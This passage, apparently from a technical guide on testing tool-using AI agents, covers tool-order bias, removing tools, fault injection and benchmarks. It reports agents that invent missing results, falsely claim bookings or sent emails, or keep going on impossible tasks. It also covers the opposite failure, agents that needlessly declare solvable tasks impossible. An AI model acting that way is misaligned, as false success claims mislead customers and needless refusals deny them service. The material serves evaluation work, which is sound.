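Newer models still do this. Li and colleagues tested five of them in August and September 2026, with requests such as placing an order or sending an email. In one experiment, the model had to choose between two order-placing tools that differed only in name. All five models picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials.

Order mattered much less when there was a good reason to prefer one tool. Li and colleagues offered five models two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five always picked the tool that could send one, even if it was listed second. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports a similar result. Its 15 tools had different functions, and all but the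 smallest of the instruction-trained models chose correctly nearly 100% of the time, wherever the right tool was in the list.

However, models don't always choose the right tool. When Li and colleagues also renamed a field of the only suitable email tool from "to" to "recipient_id", three of the five models picked that tool in only 53% to 67% of the trials that required a copy.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) found that the order of two tools could determine whether a model chose the right one. One tool had a description full of praise but a limit too small for the task, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file. The other tool could do the job. GPT-5.4-nano strongly favoured whichever tool came second. It picked the capable tool in 49% of trials overall, but the published figures imply a rate of about 85% when that tool was second and about 14% when it was first. Wang made this comparison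 after seeing the data, on four kinds of task.

The direction of the preference is hard to predict. With two identical listings, the same model favoured the first by 72 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the first-listed tool in several of the two-tool comparisons by Li and colleagues, but chose it in only 21% of Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings. The tasks, descriptions and settings all differed, so it isn't clear what reversed the preference. A tester therefore has to run several orders in the harness that customers will use, rather than look up a model's bias in a paper and correct for it.

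These experiments measured a single choice. Li and colleagues never ran the tools, and they turned off the models' "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) or set it to a minimum. An agent that reasons first, or can try another tool after a disappointing result, may be less sensitive to order.

The booking agent's five tools each do a different job, so shuffling them would probably make little difference. But if its owner added a second flight search from another company, the order of the list could determine which company's flights the customer sees, and the agent might miss the cheapest flight without making any visible error.

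### Telling order from chance

Identical runs can also end differently, so the tester has to run each order several times and check whether results vary more between orders than within one.

Five flights have 120 possible orders, and 15 tools have more than a trillion, so the tester first has to choose a sample. *BiasBusters* (2025), which studied choices among five interchangeable tools, ran each query five times and rotated the list each time, from A B C D E to B C D E A and so on. Rotation puts every item in every position exactly once, but it hardly changes which items are next to each other, since B comes right after A in four of the five lists. If the agent goes wrong only when a particular flight comes just before the cheapest one, rotations may show the problem in four of the five lists or in none. Adding the reversed list and a few random orders gives each item more varied neighbours.

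It is also sensible to mix the runs of different orders, as Li and colleagues did, rather than finish one order before starting the next. Otherwise the tester could mistake the effects of a busy server for the effects of whichever order was running at the time.

Suppose the search returns five flights and the tester rotates them, with 20 runs of each order. Two invented agents get these results:

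| Place of the cheapest flight | Agent A: successes in 20 runs | Agent B: successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19 | 19 |
| 2nd | 19 | 15 |
| 3rd | 18 | 17 |
| 4th | 17 | 18 |
| 5th | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Variance of the five counts | 11.2 | 3.2 |

Both agents succeed in 84% of runs. If order made no difference, the number of successes in 20 runs would still vary by chance, with a variance of about:

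20 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 2.7

Agent B's variance of 3.2 is close to what chance predicts. Its results range from 15 to 19, and chance alone would produce a spread at least that wide about 30% of the time. Agent A's variance is about four times the predicted value, and chance would produce a spread that large in well under 1% of tests. The tester can check this without a formula by having a computer deal the 84 successes and 16 failures at random into five groups of 20, many thousands of times, and counting how often the groups differ at least as much as the real ones did.

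One run per order would not have revealed the difference. If the success rates in the table are the true ones, agent A has a 38% chance of passing all five runs. Agent B has a 42% chance if its true success rate is 84% in every order.

The two agents also need different repairs. Agent A has trouble when the cheapest flight comes last, perhaps because it stops comparing too early. Agent B fails at about the same rate in any order, so its owner should look for a cause other than input order. Before repairing agent A, the tester should run the worst order again, because the lowest of five results is probably partly due to bad luck. The true success rate for that order may well be higher than 55%.

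The ratio R from the first section, which divides accuracy under a perturbation by accuracy at baseline, is a poor measure for this test because the choice of baseline order is arbitrary. If agent A's baseline lists the cheapest flight first, the other four orders give an R of 0.86. If the baseline lists it last, the agent does better in the other orders, so R is capped at 1, a perfect score. Reporting the success rate for each order, or at least the best and worst rates, avoids this problem.

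If a test covers several tasks, the tester should compare results across input orders within each task before averaging over tasks. An agent that favours the top of the list does well on tasks where the right answer is at the top and badly on the others. Reordering can therefore raise its score on some tasks and lower it on others, so the average can stay the same even though the result on every task depends on order.

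A result like agent B's doesn't prove that order has no effect. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with one order and 80% with another, 20 runs of each will usually be too few to detect the difference. The tester can say only that the test found no large effect among the orders it sampled.

The same reasoning applies to the agent's path. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, compare trajectories with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is:

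average similarity within order 1 + average similarity within order 2 − 2 × average similarity between the orders

If the similarity is 0.87 both within each order and between the two orders, the result is 0, and the order has made no measurable difference to the path. If the similarity between the orders is only 0.70, the result is 0.34. The similarity score has to meet certain mathematical conditions. The tool-sequence similarity from the previous section may not meet them, so Raj and colleagues use a related score that does.

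Their separate test for final results is less suitable here. It assumes that a reliable agent gives perfectly consistent results, and rejects that assumption when results differ. Agent B would fail this test with enough tasks, even though order doesn't affect it.

When a tester has confirmed that order affects the results, the simplest repair is often to change the harness. For agent A, the harness could sort the flights by price before passing them to the model, so that the cheapest always came first. This makes the results repeatable, but the model keeps its weakness, which would affect the results again if the sorting failed. For public directories of tools, Wang recommends a random order, which shares the advantage of the top place among the providers but doesn't help any particular customer get the better tool. Presenting each tool's limits as separate fields and removing the praise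 did more for customers. In the tasks with numeric limits, it raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% and reduced the gap between the two places in the list from 71 points to 20.

### Published tests that combine order with other changes

Several broad tests of agent reliability include reordering but don't isolate its effect, because they also change other things. In Gupta's experiments, the lightest level of perturbation includes reordered constraints, synonyms and different date formats, although the paper's earlier definitions put reordering one level higher. Each configuration had only two runs. The published drop in success under perturbation may have come from reordering, the other changes or both.

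Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have a more detailed protocol for changing the agent's environment. It has three levels:

- mild, which changes only the naming style, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber";
- medium, which also changes date, time and number formats and the structure of the text or the tool's response;
- severe, which adds abbreviations such as "flt_no", irrelevant text and a different nesting of the data.

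The published results use the medium level. In a typical change to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", a booking status of "confirmed" becomes "CONFIRMED", and the whole response is nested inside another layer of data. The protocol also renames the parameters the agent must supply. The software translates them back before the call reaches the database, so the database works as before.

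The same paper gives reordered JSON fields as an example in its definition of environment robustness, but the changes it lists for τ-bench don't include reordering. Its list for GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, includes reordered bullet points, changes of tone and added irrelevant text. Rabanser and colleagues also have a protocol for rewording requests. One of its levels reorders information, but their main results use another level, which imitates the typing errors and abbreviations of real users.

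Most of the tested models scored close to the maximum for environment robustness, which suggests that changes of naming and format at this strength did little harm on average. The τ-bench scores provide no evidence about order. The GAIA scores are weak evidence that reordering bullet points is harmless, because if several changes together have no effect, probably none of them has a large effect on its own, unless two effects cancelled out.

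Raj and colleagues did test one kind of reordering separately, by shuffling the column headers in the input databases of 64 data-processing tasks. They ran each version three times with two agents. The Codex harness with GPT-5-mini varied mostly near the start, in how many commands it used to explore the data. OpenHands with Kimi-K2 began in much the same way each time but diverged when it first had to write database code that used the shuffled columns.

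With the columns shuffled, the order of actions was moderately similar across runs for the first agent, at about 0.65, and less similar for the second, at 0.43. Each agent's score was almost the same when the researchers translated the headers or changed the time format instead. Three unrelated changes are unlikely to disturb an agent by nearly the same amount, so much of this variation would probably have occurred without the shuffling.

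## What does the agent do when a tool is taken away?

Removing a tool can change what the right result is, whereas shuffling the inputs should not. If the booking agent has no way to charge a card, the best it can do is tell the customer so. Before running the test, the tester therefore has to work out what the agent could still achieve without each tool.

### Three ways to remove a tool

A tester can remove a tool in three ways. The results are not interchangeable, because the agent knows different things in each case.

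One way to remove a tool is to leave it out of the list the model receives at the start of the run. The agent can then notice that the tool is missing before it does anything. For example, a careful booking agent that has no confirm tool stops before it holds a seat or charges a card.

Another way to remove a tool is to keep it in the list but return an error every time the agent calls it. The agent can't discover the problem until it makes the call, and by then it may have already done something consequential, such as charging a customer's card. If the error message states that the tool no longer exists, the agent has good reason to stop calling it, but a "service unavailable" error might clear after a retry. A tester shouldn't penalise an agent for retrying if nothing in the message suggested that the failure was permanent.

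A tool can also work at first and disappear later in the run. The agent's trajectory then contains successful calls to the tool, and the agent may have made commitments that depend on it. Suppose the booking agent's charge tool also issues refunds. If that tool disappears after the agent has charged the customer, and the confirmation then fails, the agent can neither finish the booking nor return the money. It should tell the customer exactly what has happened and hand the case to a person.

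In this third test, the harness should remove the tool after a particular event, such as the first successful charge, rather than at a fixed step, because different runs reach the charge at different steps. The harness should also record whether the model received an updated list of tools, because an agent with an outdated list will call the missing tool, which is not a failure of the agent.

### What the agent can still achieve

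Removing a tool has one of three effects on a task:

- The task is substitutable if another tool can do the same job. The agent should use that tool and mention any difference that matters to the customer.
- The task is partial if the agent can still deliver something useful that the customer would accept. It should deliver that part and say what is missing.
- The task is impossible if no permitted route remains. The agent should stop, undo what it can and report the problem.

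For the London to Paris request, the results are as follows:

| Tool removed | Effect on the task | If the tool is missing from the list | If every call returns an error | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search flights | Impossible | Stop and report | Stop and report | Holds a flight that the model made up |
| Hold a seat | Impossible, if a hold must come before the charge | Stop before charging | Stop before charging | Charges the card with no seat held |
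| Charge a card | Impossible | Stop before holding a seat | Release the seat and report | Confirms an unpaid booking |
| Confirm the booking | Impossible | Stop before holding or charging | Refund the payment, release the seat and report | Says the flight is booked because the payment went through |
| Email the itinerary | Partial | Book, show the itinerary in the final message and say that no email was sent | The same | Claims to have sent the email, or refuses to book |

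None of the five tools has a substitute. If the owner added a second flight search from another company, the agent could use one search if the other were removed. The remaining search might not list the cheapest flight, so the agent should say which search it used.

Some entries depend on the request. A customer who has to forward the itinerary email to an employer within the hour may not want the booking without the email. The tester should settle such points in the request, so that the oracle doesn't rely on a guess about what the customer would have accepted.

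The oracle also needs to recognise five kinds of failure:

- The agent invents the missing result. The oracle can look for flight numbers or prices in later calls that appear in neither the request nor any tool's response.
- It calls a tool that doesn't exist. The harness can compare every call with the list that the model received.
- It repeats a call that cannot succeed. The tester sets a limit in advance, such as two more attempts after an error that describes the failure as permanent.
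- It claims success. The oracle compares the final message with the database.
- It uses a substitute that the task didn't authorise, such as paying with another card stored in the customer's account. The tester has to list the permitted routes before the test.

Checking only the final state would miss several of these. For example, an agent that makes 20 useless calls before giving up leaves the database in the same state as one that stops immediately.

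### Choosing which tools to remove

Removing a tool tests how an agent copes without it only if the agent needs that tool. Baseline trajectories show which tools successful runs depend on. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of tools to remove with a method called FeasiGen. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from four existing benchmarks and kept the successful trajectories. For each task, they removed the tools that appeared in all of these trajectories. This produced 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible.

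Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268 (95%) were impossible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could do the job, as when the method removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. Trajectories show only the routes that agents took, so a tester should also read the remaining tools' descriptions and the request before calling a task impossible.

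FeasiGen removes all the shared tools at once, which for the booking agent would mean all five. An agent with no tools should easily notice the problem. Removing one tool at a time is a harder test and shows which missing tools the agent fails to notice. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, also recommends making tools fail one at a time before making several fail together.

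After single tools, the next step is to test pairs of tools that can replace each other. For example, a booking agent with two search tools might succeed in 20 baseline runs, using only the first search tool in 14 of them and only the second in 6. A method that looks for tools used in every run would miss both. But every run used one or the other, which suggests that removing both would make the task impossible. Removing only one tests whether the agent can switch to the other.

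Removing two tools together is also useful when one finishes the job and the other undoes it. If the confirm and refund tools both fail after the customer is charged, the agent can neither confirm the purchase nor return the money, and the test shows whether it reports this honestly.

If an agent has two interchangeable search tools and the tester disables one, the agent may call the other and never encounter the failure. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) solves this in its benchmark, ToolMaze. Whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent calls first returns an error, and the others keep working.

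### When the tool is missing from the start

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking of how well models call tools, has a missing-function category. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as covering cases where no available function can fulfil the user's request. *Reasoning through Exploration* (August 2025) reported a score of 54.5% in this category for a small model with 4 billion parameters, the highest score in the paper's comparison.

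These scores give little information about how an agent reached its answer. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out in *CAREFUL-Bench* that the leaderboard's checker for multi-turn tasks examines only the final state of the simulated service, not the calls, so extra calls don't lower the score. The scripted user also never answers a proposal, so a model that asks before paying or deleting something fails that turn. This is a serious limitation for removal tests, because asking is often the right response when the customer hasn't approved the only substitute. To reward asking, a tester needs a simulated customer who can say yes or no.

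Cheng and colleagues provide more recent results, including 445 impossible tasks built from BFCL. Their instructions told each model to check first whether the available tools could complete the task and, if not, to reply with the word STOP and the reason. They measured the false continue rate, which is the share of impossible tasks on which the model did not stop:

| Model | BFCL tasks | τ-bench tasks | Average over four benchmarks |
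|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 35.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.8% | 25.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.8% | 67.3% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 93.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.7% | 97.2% | 73.9% |

Even with explicit instructions to stop, the best model continued on almost a quarter of the tasks. Runs that continued used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped, depending on the model.

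The high rates on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, are the most relevant to the booking agent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the longer chains of dependent steps in τ-bench tasks make a missing tool harder to notice. An agent can identify the customer and look up an order before it reaches the step it can't perform.

An agent that continues without the tool doesn't necessarily claim success. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, often gave partial answers or conditional suggestions without clearly refusing. This is less helpful than a plain "I can't do this", but much less harmful than falsely telling a customer that a flight is booked.

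Cheng and colleagues also read 100 runs that they had classed as correct completions of impossible tasks. In 91% of them, the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. Their evidence doesn't rule out that the models made the answers up, because their count of "correct" completions is identical to their count of runs that continued. A tester can reduce this ambiguity by using new data, such as an invented airline with invented fares, because no model can have memorised the price of its cheapest flight.

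### When the tool is listed but never works

ToolMaze has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. In one condition, a tool fails permanently with an explicit error, such as a message that the tool no longer exists or that the account has used up its quota. In 100 of the tasks, the tools form a single chain with no alternatives, so a permanent failure makes the task impossible. The agent passes if it stops without calling the tools further down the chain. In another 100 tasks, the failed step has a substitute, and the agent passes if it switches to the substitute and finishes the task.

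Zhu and colleagues used two sets of instructions. The standard prompt told the agent to complete every part of the task. The failure-aware prompt warned that tools might fail and told the agent to stop and report if no available approach could complete a required step. The table gives the share of tasks that four of the nine models passed when a tool failed permanently:

| Model | No alternative, standard prompt | No alternative, failure-aware prompt | Substitute available, standard prompt | Substitute available, failure-aware prompt |
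|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5% | 39% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 21% | 55% | 70% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3% | 16% | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3% | 16% | 39% | 51% |

These agents were far better at switching tools than at stopping. On tasks that had a substitute tool, Qwen3.5-397B completed 42% when nothing failed and almost as many after a permanent failure. On tasks without a substitute, it completed 61% when every tool worked, but passed only 3% when a permanent failure meant it should stop.

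The standard prompt probably explains part of the gap. It told the agents to complete everything and never mentioned stopping, so an agent that continued past a broken step was partly following instructions. The failure-aware prompt is a fairer test of whether an agent can stop, and most models still failed it most of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was an exception, with its success rate rising from 9% to 60%.

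Some ToolMaze tasks can be completed through either of two chains of several tools, so the agent has to replace a whole sequence of steps when one tool fails. With a permanent failure and the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 38% of these tasks, compared with 68% of the tasks that needed a simpler substitution. Tests that only require swapping one tool for another therefore don't show whether an agent can replace a whole sequence.

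In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested a milder kind of refusal, in which the search tool reports that it has found nothing reliable. They compared this tool with an ordinary one, which returns irrelevant passages when it has no answer. They ran 557 factual questions in two versions, one where the agent could search a complete index of Wikipedia passages and one where they had removed the passages that contained the answer.

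When the tool reported a failed search, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer an average of 84% of the unanswerable questions, up from 24% with the ordinary tool. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the average rose only from 1% to 3%. These two models answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and gave a wrong or hedged answer on about 43%. The scoring matched text strings, so it probably overcounted the wrong answers somewhat.

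Whether answering from memory is a failure depends on the task. Someone who asks a factual question may be happy with a correct answer from any source, as long as the agent says where it came from. The booking agent should never answer from memory instead of searching, because fares change from hour to hour.

Search-R1, a smaller model trained specifically to search, made more searches when the tool found nothing and almost never declined to answer. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave in these cases, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had not returned. An oracle can detect these inventions by comparing what the agent says it found with what the tool returned.

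The wording of the message also affected the results. On one of the two sets of questions, Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 25% of the time after a bare code for "no result", 34% after an explanation and 70% after a message that also suggested answering "unknown". A removal test should therefore use the real tool's error messages, because clearer ones could make the agent look more honest than it will be with customers.

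Neither ToolMaze nor FeasiGen tests the third kind of removal, taking away a tool that has already worked in the same run. An agent that notices a missing tool at the start may well behave differently when it loses a tool it has already used successfully.

### Two error rates

To catch an agent that always gives up, the tester has to mix impossible tasks with solvable ones and report two rates:

false success rate = impossible runs in which the agent claims success ÷ all impossible runs

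needless surrender rate = solvable runs in which the agent declares the task impossible ÷ all solvable runs

A partial task can produce both errors. If the email tool is missing, an agent that claims to have sent the itinerary has reported a false success, and one that refuses to book the flight has given up needlessly. An agent that tries a solvable task and gets it wrong has made neither error, so the tester should count those runs separately.

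A single combined score can hide the problem. Cheng and colleagues also report the share of all tasks that a model handled correctly, either by completing a solvable task or by stopping on an impossible one. Their τ-bench set has 165 original tasks and 107 impossible ones, so an agent that replied STOP to everything would score 39% (107/272), higher than the 37% scored by the best single model, GPT-5.5.

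The mix of tasks in a test also differs from the mix in real use. Suppose an agent falsely claims success on 2% of impossible tasks and gives up on 10% of solvable ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would handle most tasks well. But if a tool is missing for 1% of 10,000 customers, the agent will tell 2 people they have a booking when they don't, and turn away 990 people it could have served. The owner has to decide how many lost bookings to accept to avoid one false confirmation, and can do so only if the two rates are reported separately.

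Some of the solvable tasks should be missing a tool that the agent doesn't need. If the booking agent also had a hotel search, the tester could remove it and ask for the same flight. An agent that has learned to stop whenever a tool is missing would fail this test, although it would pass with a complete list of tools. The list is also the same length as in the impossible version, so the agent can't succeed just by reacting to a shorter list.

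Several reported improvements were not tested on solvable tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that splitting the work between a planning model and an executing model reduced false continuation. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 58% of impossible tasks when working alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. However, they ran these pairs only on the impossible tasks, and for solvable tasks they reused the success rate of the executing model working alone. The results therefore don't show whether the planner is good at spotting missing tools or stops too readily.

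Instructions to stop can have the same side effect. When Chandradevan and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" unless it had supporting evidence, it declined 21.4% of the unanswerable questions in one set, up from 0.4%. Wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%, while correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. The model followed its instructions better, but most of the answers it withheld would have been right.

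GPT-5.5 may have given up unnecessarily in some ToolMaze tasks. With the failure-aware prompt, it responded correctly to 86% of permanent failures in tasks with no alternative. Where another chain of tools could still do the job, it recovered from only 5%, down from 11% with the standard prompt. An agent that stopped whenever a tool failed would produce this pattern, but the published rates don't show how the unsuccessful runs ended. Zhu and colleagues didn't use the failure-aware prompt in runs where every tool worked, so the results don't show whether it makes agents abandon ordinary tasks. The prompt did help agents with temporary failures, which suggests that they don't give up at every error.

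A tester can prove that an agent gave up needlessly by showing that the task was possible. *Skeptic* (2026), which studies agents that develop skills for robots, compared campaigns and counted a claim that a task was impossible as false if another campaign reached a success rate of at least 90% on it. In some of the false claims, the agent's measurements were accurate, such as a movement of 1.9 cm, but it wrongly concluded from them that the task couldn't be done. One claim relied on a measurement of the wrong object, and others copied the conclusion from a related task without any new evidence.

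The same comparison works for the booking agent. If it says that no flight is available within the price limit, and another run with the same tools and database books one for £88, the first run gave up needlessly. But a task may still be possible even if every run has failed it, which is why *Skeptic* left two claims of impossibility unrefuted.

Telling an agent to be more persistent may not fix the problem. In one *Skeptic* task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Qwen3.8-27B failed every time with the skills from its own campaign. The researchers then removed the claims of impossibility and required three different strategies before a task could count as blocked, but the model still failed every time. With a library of skills from Opus 5.5, the same model opened the drawer every time.

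## How does the agent handle timeouts and errors?

An agent that has permanently lost a tool must find another route or stop, but many failures are brief, and the agent should retry. A fault is transient if a retry can clear it, and persistent if no retry will. A single error message often doesn't show which kind it is. If the booking agent's search times out, the airline's server may be busy for two seconds or down for the day. The agent therefore has to retry a few times and, if they all fail, treat the fault as persistent.

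To test this, engineers make tools fail on purpose, which they call fault injection.

### How a fault injector works

A fault injector is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, describe one for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Their injector, MCP-Injector, handles each call in four steps:

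1. It reads the tool's name and the arguments, such as a search for flights from London to Paris.
2. It chooses whether the call should fail, with which fault and for how long, according to the tester's settings and a random number.
3. It passes the call on unchanged, delays it, alters the reply, or returns an error without contacting the tool at all.
4. It logs what it did.

The agent and the tools need no changes, but the injector might disturb the agent, for example by slowing every call. To check this, Iannillo and colleagues ran each task without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults. They found no significant difference between the first two conditions, so they could attribute the differences in the third to the faults.

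An injector for the booking agent needs at least these five faults:

| Fault | What the injector does | What the agent should do after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Sends no reply until the time limit passes, then returns a timeout error | Retry a limited number of times |
| HTTP 500 | Returns the standard code for an internal server error | Retry after a short wait |
| HTTP 429 | Returns the standard code for too many requests | Wait as long as the message asks, then retry |
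| Refused connection | Returns an error as if nothing had answered | Retry after a short wait |
| Slow response | Holds back the correct reply, for example for 30 seconds | Use the reply when it arrives |

The harness's time limit determines whether a slow response becomes a timeout. If a tool takes 30 seconds to respond, the agent receives an error under a 20-second limit, but under a 60-second limit the customer just waits longer. If the harness has no limit, a tool that never replies will hang the run. Many fault injectors save time by returning a "timeout" error immediately, which tests how the agent reacts to the error but not whether the harness stops waiting.

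The tester also has to check whether the harness delays retries after a 429 error or gives the model a tool for waiting. A language model can't pause by itself, and the harness normally runs each call as soon as the model has written it. Without a delay or a waiting tool, the model will retry too soon even if it interprets the error message correctly.

An agent can safely retry a search that times out because searching changes nothing. If a call that charges a card times out, the payment may already have gone through, so the agent has to check before repeating the call.

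*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by what the agent should do next. The agent should repeat the same call after a transient error and change the call after a fixable one. For example, if the airline renames the search tool's "max_price" field to "price_limit" and the error message gives the new name, the agent should use it. After an unrecoverable error, such as a refusal for lack of permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. A fourth group of errors has no single right action. After a "file not found" error, for instance, the agent may need to try another path or report the problem.

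An injector should include errors from each of the first three groups. Otherwise, an agent could pass by responding to every error the same way, such as always retrying when the test has only transient faults or always stopping when it has only unrecoverable ones.

### Random and scheduled faults

The tester can have each call fail with a fixed probability or schedule a fault for a particular point in the run.

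Injecting faults at random shows how the agent performs when calls fail at a given rate. For example, *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) defines a "mild" profile in which 3% of calls time out and a "harsh" one in which 10% do. The injector can also apply a different rate to an individual tool, which is useful if one service is known to be less stable than the others.

When every call has the same chance of a fault, an agent encounters more faults on longer tasks. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses rates between 0 and 50% for each step at which a fault is possible. At a rate of 10%, the chance of at least one fault is 41% for a task with five such steps and 88% for a task with 20. If the agent does worse on the longer task, the tester can't tell whether it handles faults badly or encountered more of them.

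Random faults also rarely hit the step the tester cares about most. Suppose 20% of the booking agent's calls fail, and 30% of those failures are timeouts. The single call that charges the customer will then time out in about 6 of 100 runs, while a scheduled fault can make it time out in every run.

A fault also has to last for a realistic time. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the project page of another fault injector, lists four patterns:

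- a single fault, like a brief network problem;
- a persistent fault on every call, like an expired password;
- an intermittent fault that hits each call with a probability of 30%, like an unstable connection;
- a burst, in which the first three calls fail and the rest work, like a rate limit that resets.

These patterns test different parts of a retry policy. An agent that makes three attempts gets past the intermittent fault about 97% of the time, because the chance of three failures in a row is 2.7%. The same agent never gets past the burst, because that takes four attempts.

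A scheduled fault may also fail to occur. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests agents on tasks with several user messages and schedules each fault to fire once, around the middle of the task or later. Timeouts could hit any tool, and they fired in 99% of runs. Two other faults, a missing tool and a renamed argument, could fire only when the agent called one particular tool. Although that tool was part of the task's correct solution, these faults fired in only 71% and 74% of runs, respectively.

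The researchers excluded runs in which the fault never fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. This makes sense for studying how agents react to an error, but the remaining runs aren't a random sample. An agent that goes wrong early may never call the tool set to fail, so the excluded runs probably include many failures unrelated to the fault. A tester should report results both for all runs and for those in which the fault fired.

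A tester can make random faults more repeatable with a seed, a starting number from which a program always generates the same sequence of random numbers. The faults can still differ between runs because they also depend on the agent's calls. If each call uses the next number in the sequence, an extra search shifts the numbers for all later calls, and a fault that would have hit the payment call may hit the confirmation call instead. The tester can prevent this by computing each call's random number from the seed, the tool's name and how many times the agent has called that tool.

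### The stated fault rate and the visible fault rate

A test can inject many faults but expose the model to only a few of them, as the protocol of Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton illustrates.

The fault injector introduces a fault into 20% of calls. Of these faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% are HTTP 500 errors, 20% are rate limits and 15% are network errors. The remaining 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty replies.

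Rabanser and colleagues write that the agent may then retry the operation up to three times. In their published pseudocode (an outline of the program), however, the injector itself does the retrying. It has a 30% chance of clearing the fault on the first attempt, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If any attempt succeeds, the agent receives the normal reply and no sign that anything went wrong. It sees an error only if all three attempts fail:

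visible fault rate = 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

By this calculation, the agent sees an error in 2.1% of calls. Even if the injector faulted every call, that share would rise to only 10.5%.

The difference has a large effect on R, the accuracy under faults divided by the baseline accuracy. Consider an agent with no ability to recover, which fails the task whenever it sees a single fault. If every run has ten calls, its results would be:

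| | Without hidden retries | With hidden retries |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that fail visibly | 20% | 2.1% |
| Runs with at least one visible fault | 89% | 19% |
| R for an agent that never recovers | 0.11 | 0.81 |

With hidden retries, the worst possible agent still scores 0.81, so every agent scores between 0.81 and 1. With five calls per run, the worst agent would score 0.90.

Rabanser and colleagues report that most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. They conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully, but note that their tests cover only some of the disruptions that agents meet in use. The hidden retries could also explain these scores. The figures in the table are calculated from the pseudocode, so they apply only if the program behind the published scores works the same way. If it does, a score near 1 is weak evidence of how well a model recovers.

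*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations with four kinds of tool-execution fault, running each test ten times. The agents passed 92% of these runs on average, which may mean that the models recovered well from these faults. Two agents built on Google's Gemini passed all 40 of their runs, while one built on Llama passed 26. The agents passed only about half of the tests in which the tool returned poor data. Ten runs of each test is a small sample.

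A fault injector should log how often it injected a fault and how often one reached the model. Counting the runs in which no fault reached the model is also useful. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition (12%) encountered no fault. The agents' average score fell by 60% with those runs included and by 67% without them.

### Recovery by the harness and by the model

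Hidden retries are useful in a product, although they are a problem when testing the model. A few lines of ordinary code can repeat a failed search more cheaply and predictably than a language model can. Woo and colleagues found several harnesses with features for handling tool failures. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model advice about the failure. LangChain offers a similar retry component, and OpenAI's Agents SDK turns the error into a message for the model. In an October 2026 survey, Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these features.

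A fault injector placed between the tool and the retry code tests the whole product, including the retry code. To test how the model handles faults, the injector can sit between the retry code and the model, so that every fault reaches the model.

Suppose the booking agent's harness retries failed searches. The tester makes the first search time out and lets all later ones work, with 100 runs in each condition:

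| Condition | Runs in which the model saw the error | Correct bookings |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 94 |
| Fault between the tool and the retry code | 0 | 94 |
| Fault between the retry code and the model | 100 | 80 |

The harness's retries let the product handle this fault, but the model alone would lose about 14 bookings in 100. The owner would discover this weakness if an outage outlasted the retries or someone turned them off.

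Retries at several levels can multiply. If the harness makes four attempts for each call, and the model makes three calls before giving up, the airline receives 12 requests. If the original problem was a rate limit, the extra requests may prolong it. The injector's log should therefore count both the calls the model makes and the requests that reach the tool.

The service that runs the model can also fail. The booking agent depends on a provider's server for every decision, and if that server returns an error, no model is running to handle it. Only the harness can retry, switch to another provider or stop the run properly.

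AgentChaos tests this by changing the replies from the model's service and leaving the tools alone. Its developers compared several systems in which models work together on a task. This table gives the average loss, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

| Underlying model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
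| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
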